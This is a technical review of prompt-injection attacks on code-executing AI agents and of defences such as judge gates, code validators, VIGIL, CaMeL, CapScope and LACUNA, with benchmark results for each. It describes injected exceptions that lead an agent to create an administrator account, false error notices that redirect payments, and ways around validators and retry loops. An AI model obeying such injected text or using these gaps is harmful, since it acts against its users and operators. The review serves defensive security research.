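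The planted file resembles the rule files that Liu and colleagues tested. It is evidence that somebody is targeting coding agents through the text they read, but not that criminals are using error messages. The attack ended before it caused any known damage.

### Why the cases give no rate

A case report can prove that a particular version of a product had a flaw, since one working escape is enough. Calculating how often attacks succeed also requires a count of attempts, such as the number of sessions in which an agent read hostile text. None of these reports provides such a count for ordinary use. The companies that operate the agents are in the best position to collect it, although they would still have to work out which texts were hostile.

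The Copilot flaw's severity score of 8.8 reflects how much damage an attacker could do and what the attack requires, but it does not mean that an attack is likely. A flaw with a lower score might affect far more people if it is easier to combine with a common product.

Counting reports is also misleading, because researchers choose which products to examine. The many reports on smolagents may reflect its popularity and open code as much as its weaknesses. A simple count of submissions would also treat duplicates and rejected claims as new flaws. huntr, a platform that pays for reports of security flaws, marked as duplicates two further claims from July 2025 that programs could escape the smolagents interpreter. It judged another claim, about running code through the library's Python tool, "not applicable".

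Some flaws do not appear in public records. Anthropic fixed another escape from Claude Code's sandbox without requesting a CVE number or publishing a security bulletin at the time, according to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Silently Fixed Claude Code Null-Byte Sandbox Escape*. The flaw was present from October 2025 to March 2026. Customers relying on official records during those months would have had no reason to check whether anyone had used it against them.

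## Tests of defences that inspect code and messages

A runtime can look for an attack in the tool descriptions before the model writes a program, in the program before it runs, in the result or error before the model reads it, and in the next action before it takes effect. Felendler and colleagues propose checks on descriptions, programs and results, alongside a sandbox. *VIGIL* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check on the action.

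### Judging tool descriptions

Felendler and colleagues put a "semantic gate" between searching for tools and writing the program. A separate language model, acting as a judge, receives the user's request, the names of files and folders, and the tools' descriptions, and looks for instructions where there should only be description. If it finds any, the runtime stops and alerts the user.

The misleading file in their demonstrations is an easy case because its description explicitly instructs the agent to change the user's query. The impossible session instruction is harder because many legitimate tools require calls in a certain order. A judge strict enough to flag it would also flag those tools' documentation. A person would then have to settle each false alarm, and might soon do so out of habit.

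### Checking the program before it runs

Static validation examines a program without executing it. A parser converts the program into a syntax tree, in which each statement, import and function call is a separate node. The validator rejects the program if the tree contains anything the rules forbid. In the earlier spreadsheet example, the line `value = eval(cell)` becomes an assignment with a call to `eval` on its right-hand side, so a rule against calling `eval` catches it. The word `eval` in a comment doesn't trigger the rule, because a comment is not a call.

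The rules can be very strict when an agent's job is narrow. The agent in *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026), which answers questions about medicines, may import only four Python modules, for structured data, mathematics, text patterns and statistics. Its rules also forbid `while` loops, class definitions and functions such as `eval` and `open`. The validator rejects fewer than 1% of the agent's programs in normal use, but this figure does not measure protection against attacks. *SpatialClaw* (2026) describes an agent for spatial reasoning whose validator returns the reason for a refusal so that the model can revise its code.

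*STELP* (Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) measures both missed attacks and false alarms for a validator built at the bank Capital One. The validator executes an accepted program one node at a time, so it can enforce time limits and control which tools the program calls. To test it, the researchers had a language model insert faults, such as evaluating untrusted text or looping forever, into 164 harmless solutions to short programming problems. After checking the results by hand, they had 470 unsafe programs. The validator blocked all of them and allowed 98.1% of the harmless programs. Meta's CodeShield, which searches for known insecure patterns, blocked 68% of the unsafe programs and allowed 93% of the harmless ones.

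The comparison's design favours STELP. Shinde and colleagues gave it the minimum permissions that the harmless programs needed, then tested it on those same programs. Short programming problems need few modules and no outside tools, so almost any fault involves something STELP does not permit. An agent that handles files and contacts services would need more permissions. The 470 programs contain typical faults, not expert attempts to escape STELP's validator. Its design resembles the restricted interpreter in smolagents, which researchers have escaped more than once.

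When STELP refuses a program, another model explains the problem and suggests a repair. With this help, Llama 3.3 70B produced an acceptable version of 90.2% of the programs in fewer than two retries. The feedback is useful when a model has overreached by accident, but it would also help a model following an injected instruction find code that the validator accepts. Shinde and colleagues did not test that case.

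Some filters search for suspicious text without parsing it. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) tested such a filter on actions by coding agents. It blocked 58 of 132 attacks (43.9%) and none of 120 harmless actions. It missed attacks that wrote a dangerous command in a form not on the filter's list.

A validator that checks only the program would also miss the administrator attack, because the attack's second program calls only tools that the runtime offers. That program is harmful because the user asked only for a list, and the user's request does not appear in the program.

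Rules written for each task do not reliably solve this problem. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) tested attacks that alter a detail of something the user requested, such as the size of a refund. The agents in the tests called tools one at a time. One defence, Progent, has a model write rules for which tools and arguments each task permits. It lowered the average attack success rate only from 17.0% to 15.4%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 95.3% to 74.9%. The attacks used tools that the task needed, and the agent learned the correct values only as it worked, so the rules could rarely exclude the false ones.

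Felendler and colleagues rely on static validation to stop dangerous imports and the evaluation of text as code. They also list encoded and delayed payloads (P3.3) among the attacks it stops, although they define that class as attacks that get past such inspection. Their demonstrations did not test the validation because they included no forbidden code.

### Judging results and exceptions

Felendler and colleagues add another check between the program's output and the model. Before the agent reads a result or an exception, a judge model compares it with the user's request and the code that ran. The judge looks for results that do not fit the request and instructions inside results or error messages. If it finds either, the runtime keeps the text out of the agent's context.

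In the administrator attack, the runtime passes the malicious exception, e₁, straight to the model, which writes p₂, the program that creates the administrator account. With the gate, the judge first reads e₁ alongside the user's request for a list (q) and the first program (p₁). The exception fails both tests because it contains an order and because creating an administrator has nothing to do with listing users. The model never sees the instruction, so it has no reason to create an account in p₂.

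The user may still not get the list after the exception is blocked. Felendler and colleagues do not specify what the model receives in its place. If the model receives nothing, it may call the same tool again and trigger the same exception. A short notice from the runtime naming the failed tool would let the model try the query without that tool.

This gate acts after a program has run, so it can prevent a harmful second program but cannot undo harm done by the first. It also receives only final results and exceptions, not the values that pass between tools inside a program. In the false passkey attack, the judge would receive a request for Emma's doors, a program that looks correct and a list of doors. Yet Felendler and colleagues report that their defences blocked every demonstrated attack in every trial, and do not explain how the defences caught this one.

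They also give no false-alarm rate, and a judge can block every attack by refusing nearly everything. In an extreme case, Hegelich and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3 4B, as a judge, and it blocked all 132 attacks but also refused 118 of the 120 harmless actions. Hegelich and colleagues were promoting a rival defence, and a stronger judge would probably do much better.

Felendler and colleagues did not test the gates against an adaptive attacker, who would know about them and word the attack to get past them. The judge is a language model that reads the attacker's text, so it could be misled too. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that detection defences that stop nearly all of a fixed set of attacks often let some through once the attacker adapts.

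### Checking an action before committing to it

VIGIL depends less on recognising hostile text. One model turns the user's request into an outline of steps and a list of limits before the agent uses any tools. For a travel booking, one limit might be that the agent may pay only merchants. Another model rewrites what the tools return, along with their descriptions, to remove commands. The agent then proposes several possible courses of action without carrying them out, and a verifier checks each one. If τ is a proposed course of action, C is the list of limits and q is the request, the verifier's decision is

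V(τ) = V₁(τ, C) ∧ V₂(τ, q)

V₁ is true if the proposal respects the limits, V₂ is true if the proposal is a necessary step towards what the user wants, and ∧ means both must be true. A transfer to a private individual would fail V₁ even if an error message described it as essential. The agent would then go back and try something else.

Lin and colleagues tested VIGIL on agents that call tools one at a time, using 959 attacks in tool descriptions, results and error messages. In 150 of these, which they call "error hijacking", a tool reports a false fault or restriction and gives instructions for getting around it. In one example, the user asks the agent to read an invoice and pay the exact amount. The file-reading tool returns a notice in place of the invoice, claiming that the system cannot process exact amounts and supplying a recipient and a sum to use instead. An agent that accepts the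 notice as genuine sends the money to the attacker.

The table gives the results with and without VIGIL. In runs under attack, Lin and colleagues counted a task as completed only if the agent also avoided the attacker's goal.

| | Qwen3-Max, no defence | Qwen3-Max, VIGIL | Gemini 2.5 Pro, no defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, VIGIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error hijacking, attack success | 67.3% | 3.3% | 48.7% | 2.7% |
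| Error hijacking, tasks completed | 13.3% | 14.7% | 8.7% | 12.7% |
| All 959 attacks, attack success | 73.8% | 8.1% | 58.9% | 12.0% |
| All 959 attacks, tasks completed | 16.0% | 27.5% | 12.9% | 18.5% |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 79.6% | 74.5% | 65.3% | 40.8% |

VIGIL stopped nearly all of the error hijacking but barely increased the number of user tasks completed. With Qwen3-Max, the agent completed 22 of the 150 tasks instead of 20. Lin and colleagues emphasise that VIGIL more than doubles task completion under attack, but that is relative to stricter defences, not an unprotected agent. Still, failing to pay a user's invoice is much better than paying an attacker. How much VIGIL reduced the completion of ordinary tasks depended on the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed over a third fewer of them with VIGIL, which Lin and colleagues attribute to a cautious verifier.

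Checking actions contributed more to security than cleaning text. When Lin and colleagues removed the verifier from the Qwen3-Max agent, the success rate across all 959 attacks rose from 8.1% to 45.1%. Removing the text-cleaning step instead raised it to 24.2%.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that VIGIL may not suit tasks in which the agent learns what to do only after it starts, because VIGIL fixes its limits from the user's request. If a user asks an agent to do whatever the boss's email says, the verifier has very little to check against. In code-execution mode, the verifier would also have to judge a whole program at once.

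### Genuine advice and false advice

In VIGIL, Lin and colleagues clean tool descriptions with a prompt that tells the model to delete any sentence containing a command, a recommendation, an error message or a suggested alternative, and to delete when in doubt. If these rules were applied to exceptions in the regeneration loop, they could remove the name of the missing column along with the attacker's instruction. They would also remove much of the genuine advice that Xu and Wu found in error messages.

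A genuine message may tell the agent to log in again, and a false one may tell it to refresh a session. Both can have the same grammar and tone. To tell them apart, a filter has to check what the source has authority over. A database tool can properly report that a column does not exist and suggest another name, but it has no authority over who becomes an administrator. The prompts that Fu and colleagues tested did not make this distinction, and they either let most attacks through or blocked a lot of legitimate work.

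Zhang and colleagues build this idea into their definition of indirect prompt injection, which covers any text meant to influence a decision that its source is not authorised to make, whether or not the text contains an instruction. In one of their cases, the user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to base the refund on the platform's order record, which allows $899.99. The buyer claims in the evidence that the refund should be $1,074.99. This counts as an attack because the user named a different source for the amount. If the user had asked only for the buyer's stated reason, the buyer would have been the proper source, and a lie would have been misinformation rather than injection.

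Their benchmark has 90 such cases. For each one, they wrote attacks with the same harmful goal but up to six different justifications. They tested five models with and without a filter from the DRIFT defence that removes instructions conflicting with the user's request. The table gives the average attack success rates.

| What the planted text does | No defence | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| States a goal, such as the refund to issue | 15.0% | 2.4% |
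| Invents a rule | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| Invents a consequence | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| Misstates which actions are possible | 19.0% | 3.9% |
| Misinterprets a value the agent has seen | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| Misstates the current situation | 18.6% | 12.1% |

The filter did no visible harm to ordinary work, with 98.0% of tasks completed. It was good at catching text that gave the agent a false goal, but much worse at catching false statements about the current situation or the meaning of a value. In the two models that Zhang and colleagues examined closely, it completely removed about 80% of the false goals but only about 30% of the false statements. This weakness matters for exceptions because an ordinary error message is mostly a statement about the current situation.

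Zhang and colleagues suggest that a filter should also check whether the source is authorised to settle the decision. A runtime would often lack the information to do this. In their benchmark, every request names the source that settles the matter, but a developer who asks an agent to fix the open errors in Sentry is unlikely to spell out what a bug report may change. A runtime can also identify which tool raised an exception, but it may be unable to separate the tool developer's words in the message from those of a customer's product review.

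## Defences that limit what generated code can do

Filters and judge models sometimes miss an attack, and the model may then write the program the attacker wants. A runtime can still make that program fail by limiting what it may do. The simplest limit is a sandbox around the whole program. Finer-grained defences check each tool call, the origin of the data in the call, or the source code before the program runs.

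### What a sandbox restricts

An operating system runs each program as a process with its own memory, and can limit the processor time, files and system calls available to that process. A system call is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, for example to open a file. Process isolation adds almost no delay, but the program shares a kernel with everything else on the machine and can reach anything that hasn't been blocked.

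A container gives a group of processes its own view of the machine, with separate files, network settings and list of running programs. These processes can't see the host's files unless the operator shares them. Ordinary containers use the host's kernel directly, but tools such as Google's gVisor add a layer between the container and the kernel that handles most system calls itself.

A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware. A program that took over that kernel would still have to break through the software running the virtual machine to reach the host. Virtual machines use more memory and start more slowly, though slimmed-down versions called micro-VMs partly fix this. Any of these barriers can fail because of a bug or a wrong setting.

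All three control access to a computer's resources but do not interpret what a tool call means. A tool often runs on another server, so the sandbox has to leave the connection to that server open. The same connection carries requests to list users and requests to add them. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to send email. An injected instruction can make the agent send private data in an ordinary-looking message, and neither gVisor nor a micro-VM would block it.

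### A plan written before the data arrives

CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning"), which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, divides the work between two models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python that, for example, excludes arbitrary `while` loops. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter runs the plan, calls the tools, and gets a value from the quarantined model whenever the plan needs one.

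Suppose the user wants to tell Bob about a meeting, and Bob's address is somewhere in a chat channel. The plan might look like this:

```python
messages = read_channel("general")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", messages)
send_message(address, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

An attacker who can post in the channel might get the quarantined model to return the wrong address. But because the plan already exists, that model can only fill in the variable `address`, not add a step that deletes the channel.

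To deal with the wrong address, the interpreter labels each value with its sources and the people allowed to read it. Debenedetti and colleagues call these labels capabilities, although the labels describe data and do not grant a power by themselves. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function checks the tool's name, its arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call. A policy might deny messages to any address that came from a public channel, or require that the recipient be allowed to read the content.

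The first of those policies would also block the message to the real Bob. Much of CaMeL's loss of usefulness comes from cases like this, where a legitimate task depends on untrusted data.

### What an exception can carry back to the planner

According to *SPA* (2026), CaMeL's privileged model never sees the values that a plan produces while it runs. It sees the user's request and the tools' descriptions. ACE, another design discussed in *SPA*, hides the descriptions from its planner too. The planner asks for an abstract kind of tool, and a later stage matches that to an installed one. The planner would therefore not see a false instruction in a description, such as the one about refreshing the database session.

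When a plan fails, CaMeL lets the privileged model try again. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) explains that this retry loop is ordinary Python code that runs outside the interpreter that tracks labels. CaMeL censors the error message before the model reads it, but there is no formal guarantee that this removes everything harmful. The next attempt also starts with no labels, even though the model wrote it after reading an error that may have depended on secret or untrusted data.

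Even a fully censored error reveals that the attempt failed. If a plan fails only when an account balance is above some threshold, whether it fails reveals one bit about the balance. One bit is rarely serious, but the loop can repeat the test with different thresholds. If the balance is a whole number of dollars below one million, it has fewer than 2²⁰ possible values, so 20 such tests would identify it exactly. An honest planner has little reason to write these plans. A limit of three executions, like the one in Rai's runtime, would also keep the leak to about three bits.

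Garby and colleagues found two further gaps in the interpreter. When a program changes a variable only if a secret condition holds, CaMeL labels the variable as secret only if the change takes place. Otherwise the variable stays public, and its unchanged value reveals that the condition was false. The interpreter also treated text from the plan as trusted even after an untrusted value had been inserted into it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents and inherits the problem with unchanged variables. It avoids the leak through retries by never retrying a failed plan.

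Other designs keep the retries but change what information the planner gets from them. Randori, an agent that Garby and colleagues built, first tests its program on artificial data, where no attacker can write the errors. The agent revises the program until it works, and only then runs it on real accounts. These tests can't reveal a fault that occurs only on the real server.

*Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) replaces error text with a choice from a fixed list. In this system, a planner assigns steps to several agents, any of which may be malicious. An agent that fails picks a reason from the list, and the planner sees only the matching template. The planner can then change the plan only through a fixed set of repairs, and the new plan must pass the same policy checks as the old one. A choice among k reasons carries at most log₂ k bits, or four bits for a list of 16. An attacker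 can still choose the reason that leads to the repair most useful to them, but cannot describe a new goal.

With GPT-5.6 Sol, Kaer blocked 92.3% of attacks, and with GPT-5.6 Terra it blocked 88.0%. Magentic-One, an undefended system that replans from what its agents report, blocked 35.0% and 47.8%, respectively. Kaer completed 64.3% and 65.7% of ordinary tasks, while ControlValve, an earlier defence, completed 54.3% and 34.3%. Most of the attacks that still worked against Kaer used false outputs from steps reported as successful. In a comparison that added a model to check those outputs, the share of attacks blocked rose from about 87% to 96.8% with both Sol and Terra.

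A fixed list of error messages suits a planner that assigns steps better than a model that writes code, because the model cannot determine from "Missing data" that the column is called "Price" and not "price". The Baya web agent allows a little more detail. In an example from Chow and colleagues, its planner receives the name of the function that failed and the website's numeric status code.

### What CaMeL's policies cost

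Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL and Randori on the banking part of AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants prompt injections in the material an agent reads. The banking part has 16 user tasks and nine attacks, and they repeated every combination three times. They ran CaMeL with its policies switched off and then on. Some of CaMeL's runs under attack did not finish, so its attack figures exclude them.

| | GPT-5.2, tasks completed | GPT-5.2, successful attacks | MiMo-v2.5, tasks completed | MiMo-v2.5, successful attacks |
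|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policies | 66.7% | 1 of 240 | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL with policies | 37.5% | 0 of 231 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | 75.0% | 2 of 432 | 64.6% | 0 of 432 |

Separating the two models stopped nearly all the attacks, even without policies. Enabling the policies stopped the rest but cut the number of completed tasks by almost half. That is a poor tradeoff on this benchmark, but the benchmark's attacks are fixed, and an attacker who knew the design would target the data instead of the plan.

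Randori also checks labels but lets its program endorse a value, or mark untrusted data as trusted. The model decides on endorsements before it reads any outside data. When Garby and colleagues removed this option, the share of tasks completed fell from 75.0% to 62.5% with Qwen3.7-plus and from 64.6% to 54.2% with MiMo-v2.5. With only 16 different tasks, the margins of error are around 20 percentage points, so the table does not show that Randori is more useful than CaMeL without policies.

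### CapScope's permissions for each agent

CapScope, a design for coding agents, does not track data. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, define a capability as a pair, Cap[e, φ]. Here e is a type of effect (reading a file, writing a file or executing a command) and φ is a predicate, a test that is either true or false of the call's arguments. A capability covers a call to tool t with arguments a when

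eff(t) = e and φ(a) is true,

where eff(t) is the type of effect that the tool has. The runtime keeps each agent's capabilities outside the model's context and refuses any call that none of them covers.

Before any agent reads the project's files, a separate model call receives the user's request and the file names, and predicts what the task will need. Ordinary code turns this prediction into a fixed upper limit on permissions. When the main agent delegates part of the work, it requests a set of capabilities for the new agent. The runtime grants a capability with predicate φ′ only if the limit contains a capability of the same effect type with a predicate φ such that φ′(a) implies φ(a) for all arguments a. Delegation can therefore narrow a permission but never widen it.

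Consider a user who wants a failing login test repaired. The main agent gives one agent, the runner, the job of running the tests. The runner holds two capabilities:

- Cap[Read, the path is inside `tests/`]
- Cap[Exec, the command begins with `pytest`]

The runner calls the shell with `pytest tests/test_auth.py`. The shell's effect type is Exec, and the command begins with `pytest`, so the second capability covers the call and the tests run. If the command had included a second program, the runtime would have split the command and checked each part.

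An attacker alters a test file so that its output includes a false notice that a signing key must be replaced in `src/auth/keys.py`. The runner acts on the notice and tries to write to that file. The runtime blocks the write because the runner has no capability with the effect type Write. A list of forbidden paths would probably have allowed the change, because the file is ordinary source code.

Another agent, the patcher, does need to write in `src/`, so its capability would permit the same change. If the runner passed on the false notice and the patcher acted on it, the attack could succeed. Giving the patcher write access only to the file that contains the bug would prevent this, provided the main agent could identify that file.

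Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on five small Python repairs, with instructions planted in five kinds of material. They did 75 runs under each set of rules, all with agents using qwen3.5-flash.

| Rules | Attack carried out | Repair completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 47 | 72 | 145 seconds |
| One fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 140 seconds |
| One policy per task, shared by all agents | 33 | 68 | 194 seconds |
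| CapScope | 3 | 68 | 316 seconds |

The model proposed the attacker's action in 34 of the 75 CapScope runs, and the runtime blocked it in nearly all of them. CapScope did not make the model itself harder to fool. When the attacker's instructions were in a command's output, the case closest to an exception, the attack succeeded in four of 15 runs under the shared policy and in none under CapScope.

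The three successful attacks all came from an AGENTS.md file, which the main agent reads before it delegates. Bouras and colleagues attribute such failures to over-broad grants, such as access to a whole folder when the job needs one file. The injected text can also change how the main agent describes a job, so that the new agent gets a capability the attacker wants. The frozen limit still applies, but it has to allow everything the whole task needs.

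Two of the seven repairs that failed did so because the initial prediction left out permission to write the source file. In two more, the runner worked out the right change, but no agent with permission to write received it. The remaining three passed the tests but ran out of time. The model spent much of the extra time retrying refused calls, so letting a person stop the agent after one suspicious request might save some of that time.

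CapScope also needs a sandbox because running `pytest` executes code from the project, and the runtime does not check what that code does once it is running. The same problem would arise in code-execution mode if the runtime checked only the request to run a program. The runtime would have to check each tool call the program makes, and a sandbox would have to block every other way for the program to access anything outside the sandbox.

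### LACUNA's compiler

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checks generated code before any of it runs. A developer writes a program in Scala and leaves a gap for the model to fill, with a description of the task and the expected type of the result. When execution reaches the gap, the model writes the code and the compiler checks it as if the developer had typed it there. If the check fails, none of the generated code runs, whereas a Python program may change a record before crashing on a later line.

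In LACUNA, a capability is a value in the program, such as an object that permits access to files. Code can use only values in scope, meaning those visible at the gap. If the developer has not put a network object in scope, code that tries to use one does not compile.

The compiler also checks whether a capability can escape the block where it is meant to be used. For example, a program may provide a file object, `io`, for use only inside one block. Code that the model writes there can read a file and return the text, because text gives no further access. But a function that reads files later must retain `io`. Scala records this in the function's type, `String ->{io} String`, where the braces list the retained capabilities. The compiler rejects code that returns such a function from the block, because `io` would escape with it.

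When a check fails, the model receives the compiler's error message and generates the code again. This regeneration loop is safer than one that uses error messages from tools. However, tools can still raise exceptions while accepted code is running. If the program includes the text of those exceptions in a later request to the model, that text can mislead the model, and only the scope limits what the generated code can do.

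The table compares LACUNA with CaMeL on four parts of AgentDojo. Zhao and colleagues took the CaMeL figures from Debenedetti and colleagues' paper and did not rerun CaMeL themselves.

| | CaMeL, Gemini 2.5 Pro | LACUNA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL, o4-mini | LACUNA, o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking tasks completed | 52.8% | 63.2% | 62.5% | 66.0% |
| Workspace tasks completed | 53.8% | 56.3% | 81.4% | 55.5% |
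| Slack tasks completed | 48.6% | 42.9% | 68.6% | 49.5% |
| Travel tasks completed | 1.4% | 63.6% | 74.3% | 71.4% |
| Successful attacks, of 949 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

Neither design is clearly more useful. CaMeL completed almost no travel tasks with one model and about three-quarters with the other, so the result depends heavily on how well a model works within the restrictions. Zhao and colleagues explain that LACUNA does not stop an attacker from misusing a capability the task needs, and that a developer who grants too much access makes attacks possible again.

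LACUNA can also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes, an effect that AgentDojo does not isolate. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service conversations, LACUNA completed 76.0% of 392 tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, while an ordinary agent that called tools one at a time completed 90.0%. This gap of 14 percentage points is large, although Zhao and colleagues describe the results as "on par". The compiler rejected 22.4% of the model's code for the retail tasks. With the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it rejected 89% of the code for the telecom tasks, and most attempts there made no progress. One possible reason for these rejections is that models have probably seen much less Scala than Python in training.

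Scala programs can get around the check by looking up functions by name while they run, or by starting another program outside the language. A compiler setting called safe mode forbids both, and Zhao and colleagues recommend using it. Capability tracking is an experimental feature of Scala.

### What is proved and what is measured

Unlike a benchmark, which can show only that a defence stopped the attacks tested, a proof can cover every attack of a given kind. However, the proof holds only for the property it states, within a mathematical model of the agent.

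| Design | Formal result | Attacks that succeeded in tests | Tasks completed, with a comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | No general theorem | 0 of 588 | 37.5%, against 68.8% without policies |
| Randori | Machine-checked: labelled data affects only results with a matching label, apart from whether the program finishes | 2 of 1,296 | 71.5%, against 68.8% for CaMeL without policies |
| CapScope | Written argument: every effect that runs falls within a trusted grant | 3 of 75 | 90.7%, against 96.0% without limits |
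| LACUNA | Relies on the rules of the Scala compiler | 8 of 1,898 | 76.0%, against 90.0% with ordinary tool calls |

The attack rates can't be compared directly, because the models, tasks and attacks differ. CapScope's 75 runs used a weak model and included only attacks designed to look plausible.

Each formal result has conditions. Randori's theorem covers every program in its language, including programs that a model writes, but an endorsement deliberately turns off protection against untrusted data for one value, though secrets remain protected. CapScope's argument depends on the runtime detecting every effect and on the predicates being written correctly. It does not show that the grants were sensible.

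Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proves a result about a simple rule called a fence. When an agent first reads untrusted content, the runtime withdraws every tool that an injection could call, and never gives those tools back. Dongol compares the agent with an imaginary one that runs the same plan under the same rules but never obeys untrusted text. If L is the set of pairs of secret values that an attacker can tell apart by watching an agent, the real agent is "relatively secure" when

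L(real agent) ⊆ L(imaginary agent).

Injections reveal nothing that the task would not have revealed anyway. The machine-checked proof covers any plan and any wording of the attack, as long as each injection triggers a single call and secrets do not affect when the model obeys.

These proofs depend heavily on when the restrictions take effect. If they start one step after an agent reads a hostile email, the model can send out data in between. The restrictions also block legitimate work, such as replying to the email. An agent barred from every action is relatively secure, so readers need to consider such a proof alongside the number of tasks the agent completes.

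Instead of restricting what generated code can do, a system can ask the user for approval, and Dongol shows that the protection depends on what the user is asked to approve. If the user approves the next use of the email tool, an injected call can use that approval to send private data. If the user approves the exact message, the injected call can send only that message, though an attacker who can measure timing may still learn whether the private data matched the approved text.

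A defence's security proofs may not apply to the version that was tested. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks each tool call against permissions derived from the user's request and tracks where the call's data came from. *PACE* proves properties of one version of this system but tests another, which can restore a call that one of the checks blocked, or repair a call and send it without checking it again. The proofs therefore do not explain the tested version's good results. That version had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14. An attacker who adapted to it failed in all 30 attempts to exceed the user's permissions, which puts the upper 95% confidence limit on the success rate at 9.5% if the attempts are independent.

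### The administrator-account attack under each design

In that attack, a malicious exception led the model to write a second program that created an administrator, although the user had asked only who had access to door C.

CapScope's method would stop the attack if the permissions matched the request. A developer would first have to add effect types for the database, since the existing ones cover only files and commands. The request to list people needs a capability such as Cap[Query, the query only reads the user and door tables]. Creating a user is a different type of effect, so the runtime would refuse it. Unlike a check on the user's role, this would work even if the person asking is an administrator.

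The predicate matters as much as the effect type. If the query tool also accepts commands that change records, and the capability permits any query, the model could add the administrator with a query. The attack would also succeed if the initial prediction granted all six of the server's tools because they belong together.

LACUNA would stop the attack under a similar assumption, that the developer put only the connection and query functions in scope. A program that tried to add a user would then not compile, and no part of it would run. If all six functions were in scope, the program would compile and create the account.

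CaMeL's protection depends first on censoring the exception. If the planner is told only that the database tool failed, nothing prompts it to create an account. If the attacker's words got through, the labels might not help. The planner would write the new administrator's name into the plan, and Nikolaou and colleagues' scheme treats values written in the plan as trusted. A policy that checked only the name's origin would allow the call. To stop it, the policy would have to deny account creation for this task or leave the decision to the user.

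CaMeLoT could apply such a rule earlier. It translates CaMeL's plan into a diagram of possible steps and uses a standard program to check rules about their order. If a rule required the user's approval before any new account was created, CaMeLoT would reject the second program before the first tool call. It can also reject safe plans, because it checks every path through a loop, including ones that could never occur.

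In Kaer, the planner would see only a reason from the list. But the agent that called the database tool would read the full exception and might try to create the account itself. Kaer's gateway would block the attempt if the agent's step included only permission to query the database.

A fence would also work if the runtime removed the tools for adding users and granting access before the agent read its first result from the database. The task doesn't need them, so the user would lose nothing. However, Dongol's theorem doesn't guarantee this, because it covers leaks of information, and creating an account need not leak anything. The theorem also doesn't cover malicious tools.

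Choosing a policy becomes much harder if the user asks the agent to create an account for a new employee. The program then needs permission to add a user, and an attacker can exploit that permission just by changing the name or the level of access. A predicate could prevent this by allowing only the name and access level stated in the user's request. If the agent has to look them up in an email, the policy must either accept the email's values or require the user to confirm them.

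None of these designs would correct the false passkey. The agent has permission both to look up Emma's passkey and to query the doors it opens. CaMeL would label the passkey as coming from the lookup tool, but a policy that rejected passkeys from that tool would also reject the correct one.
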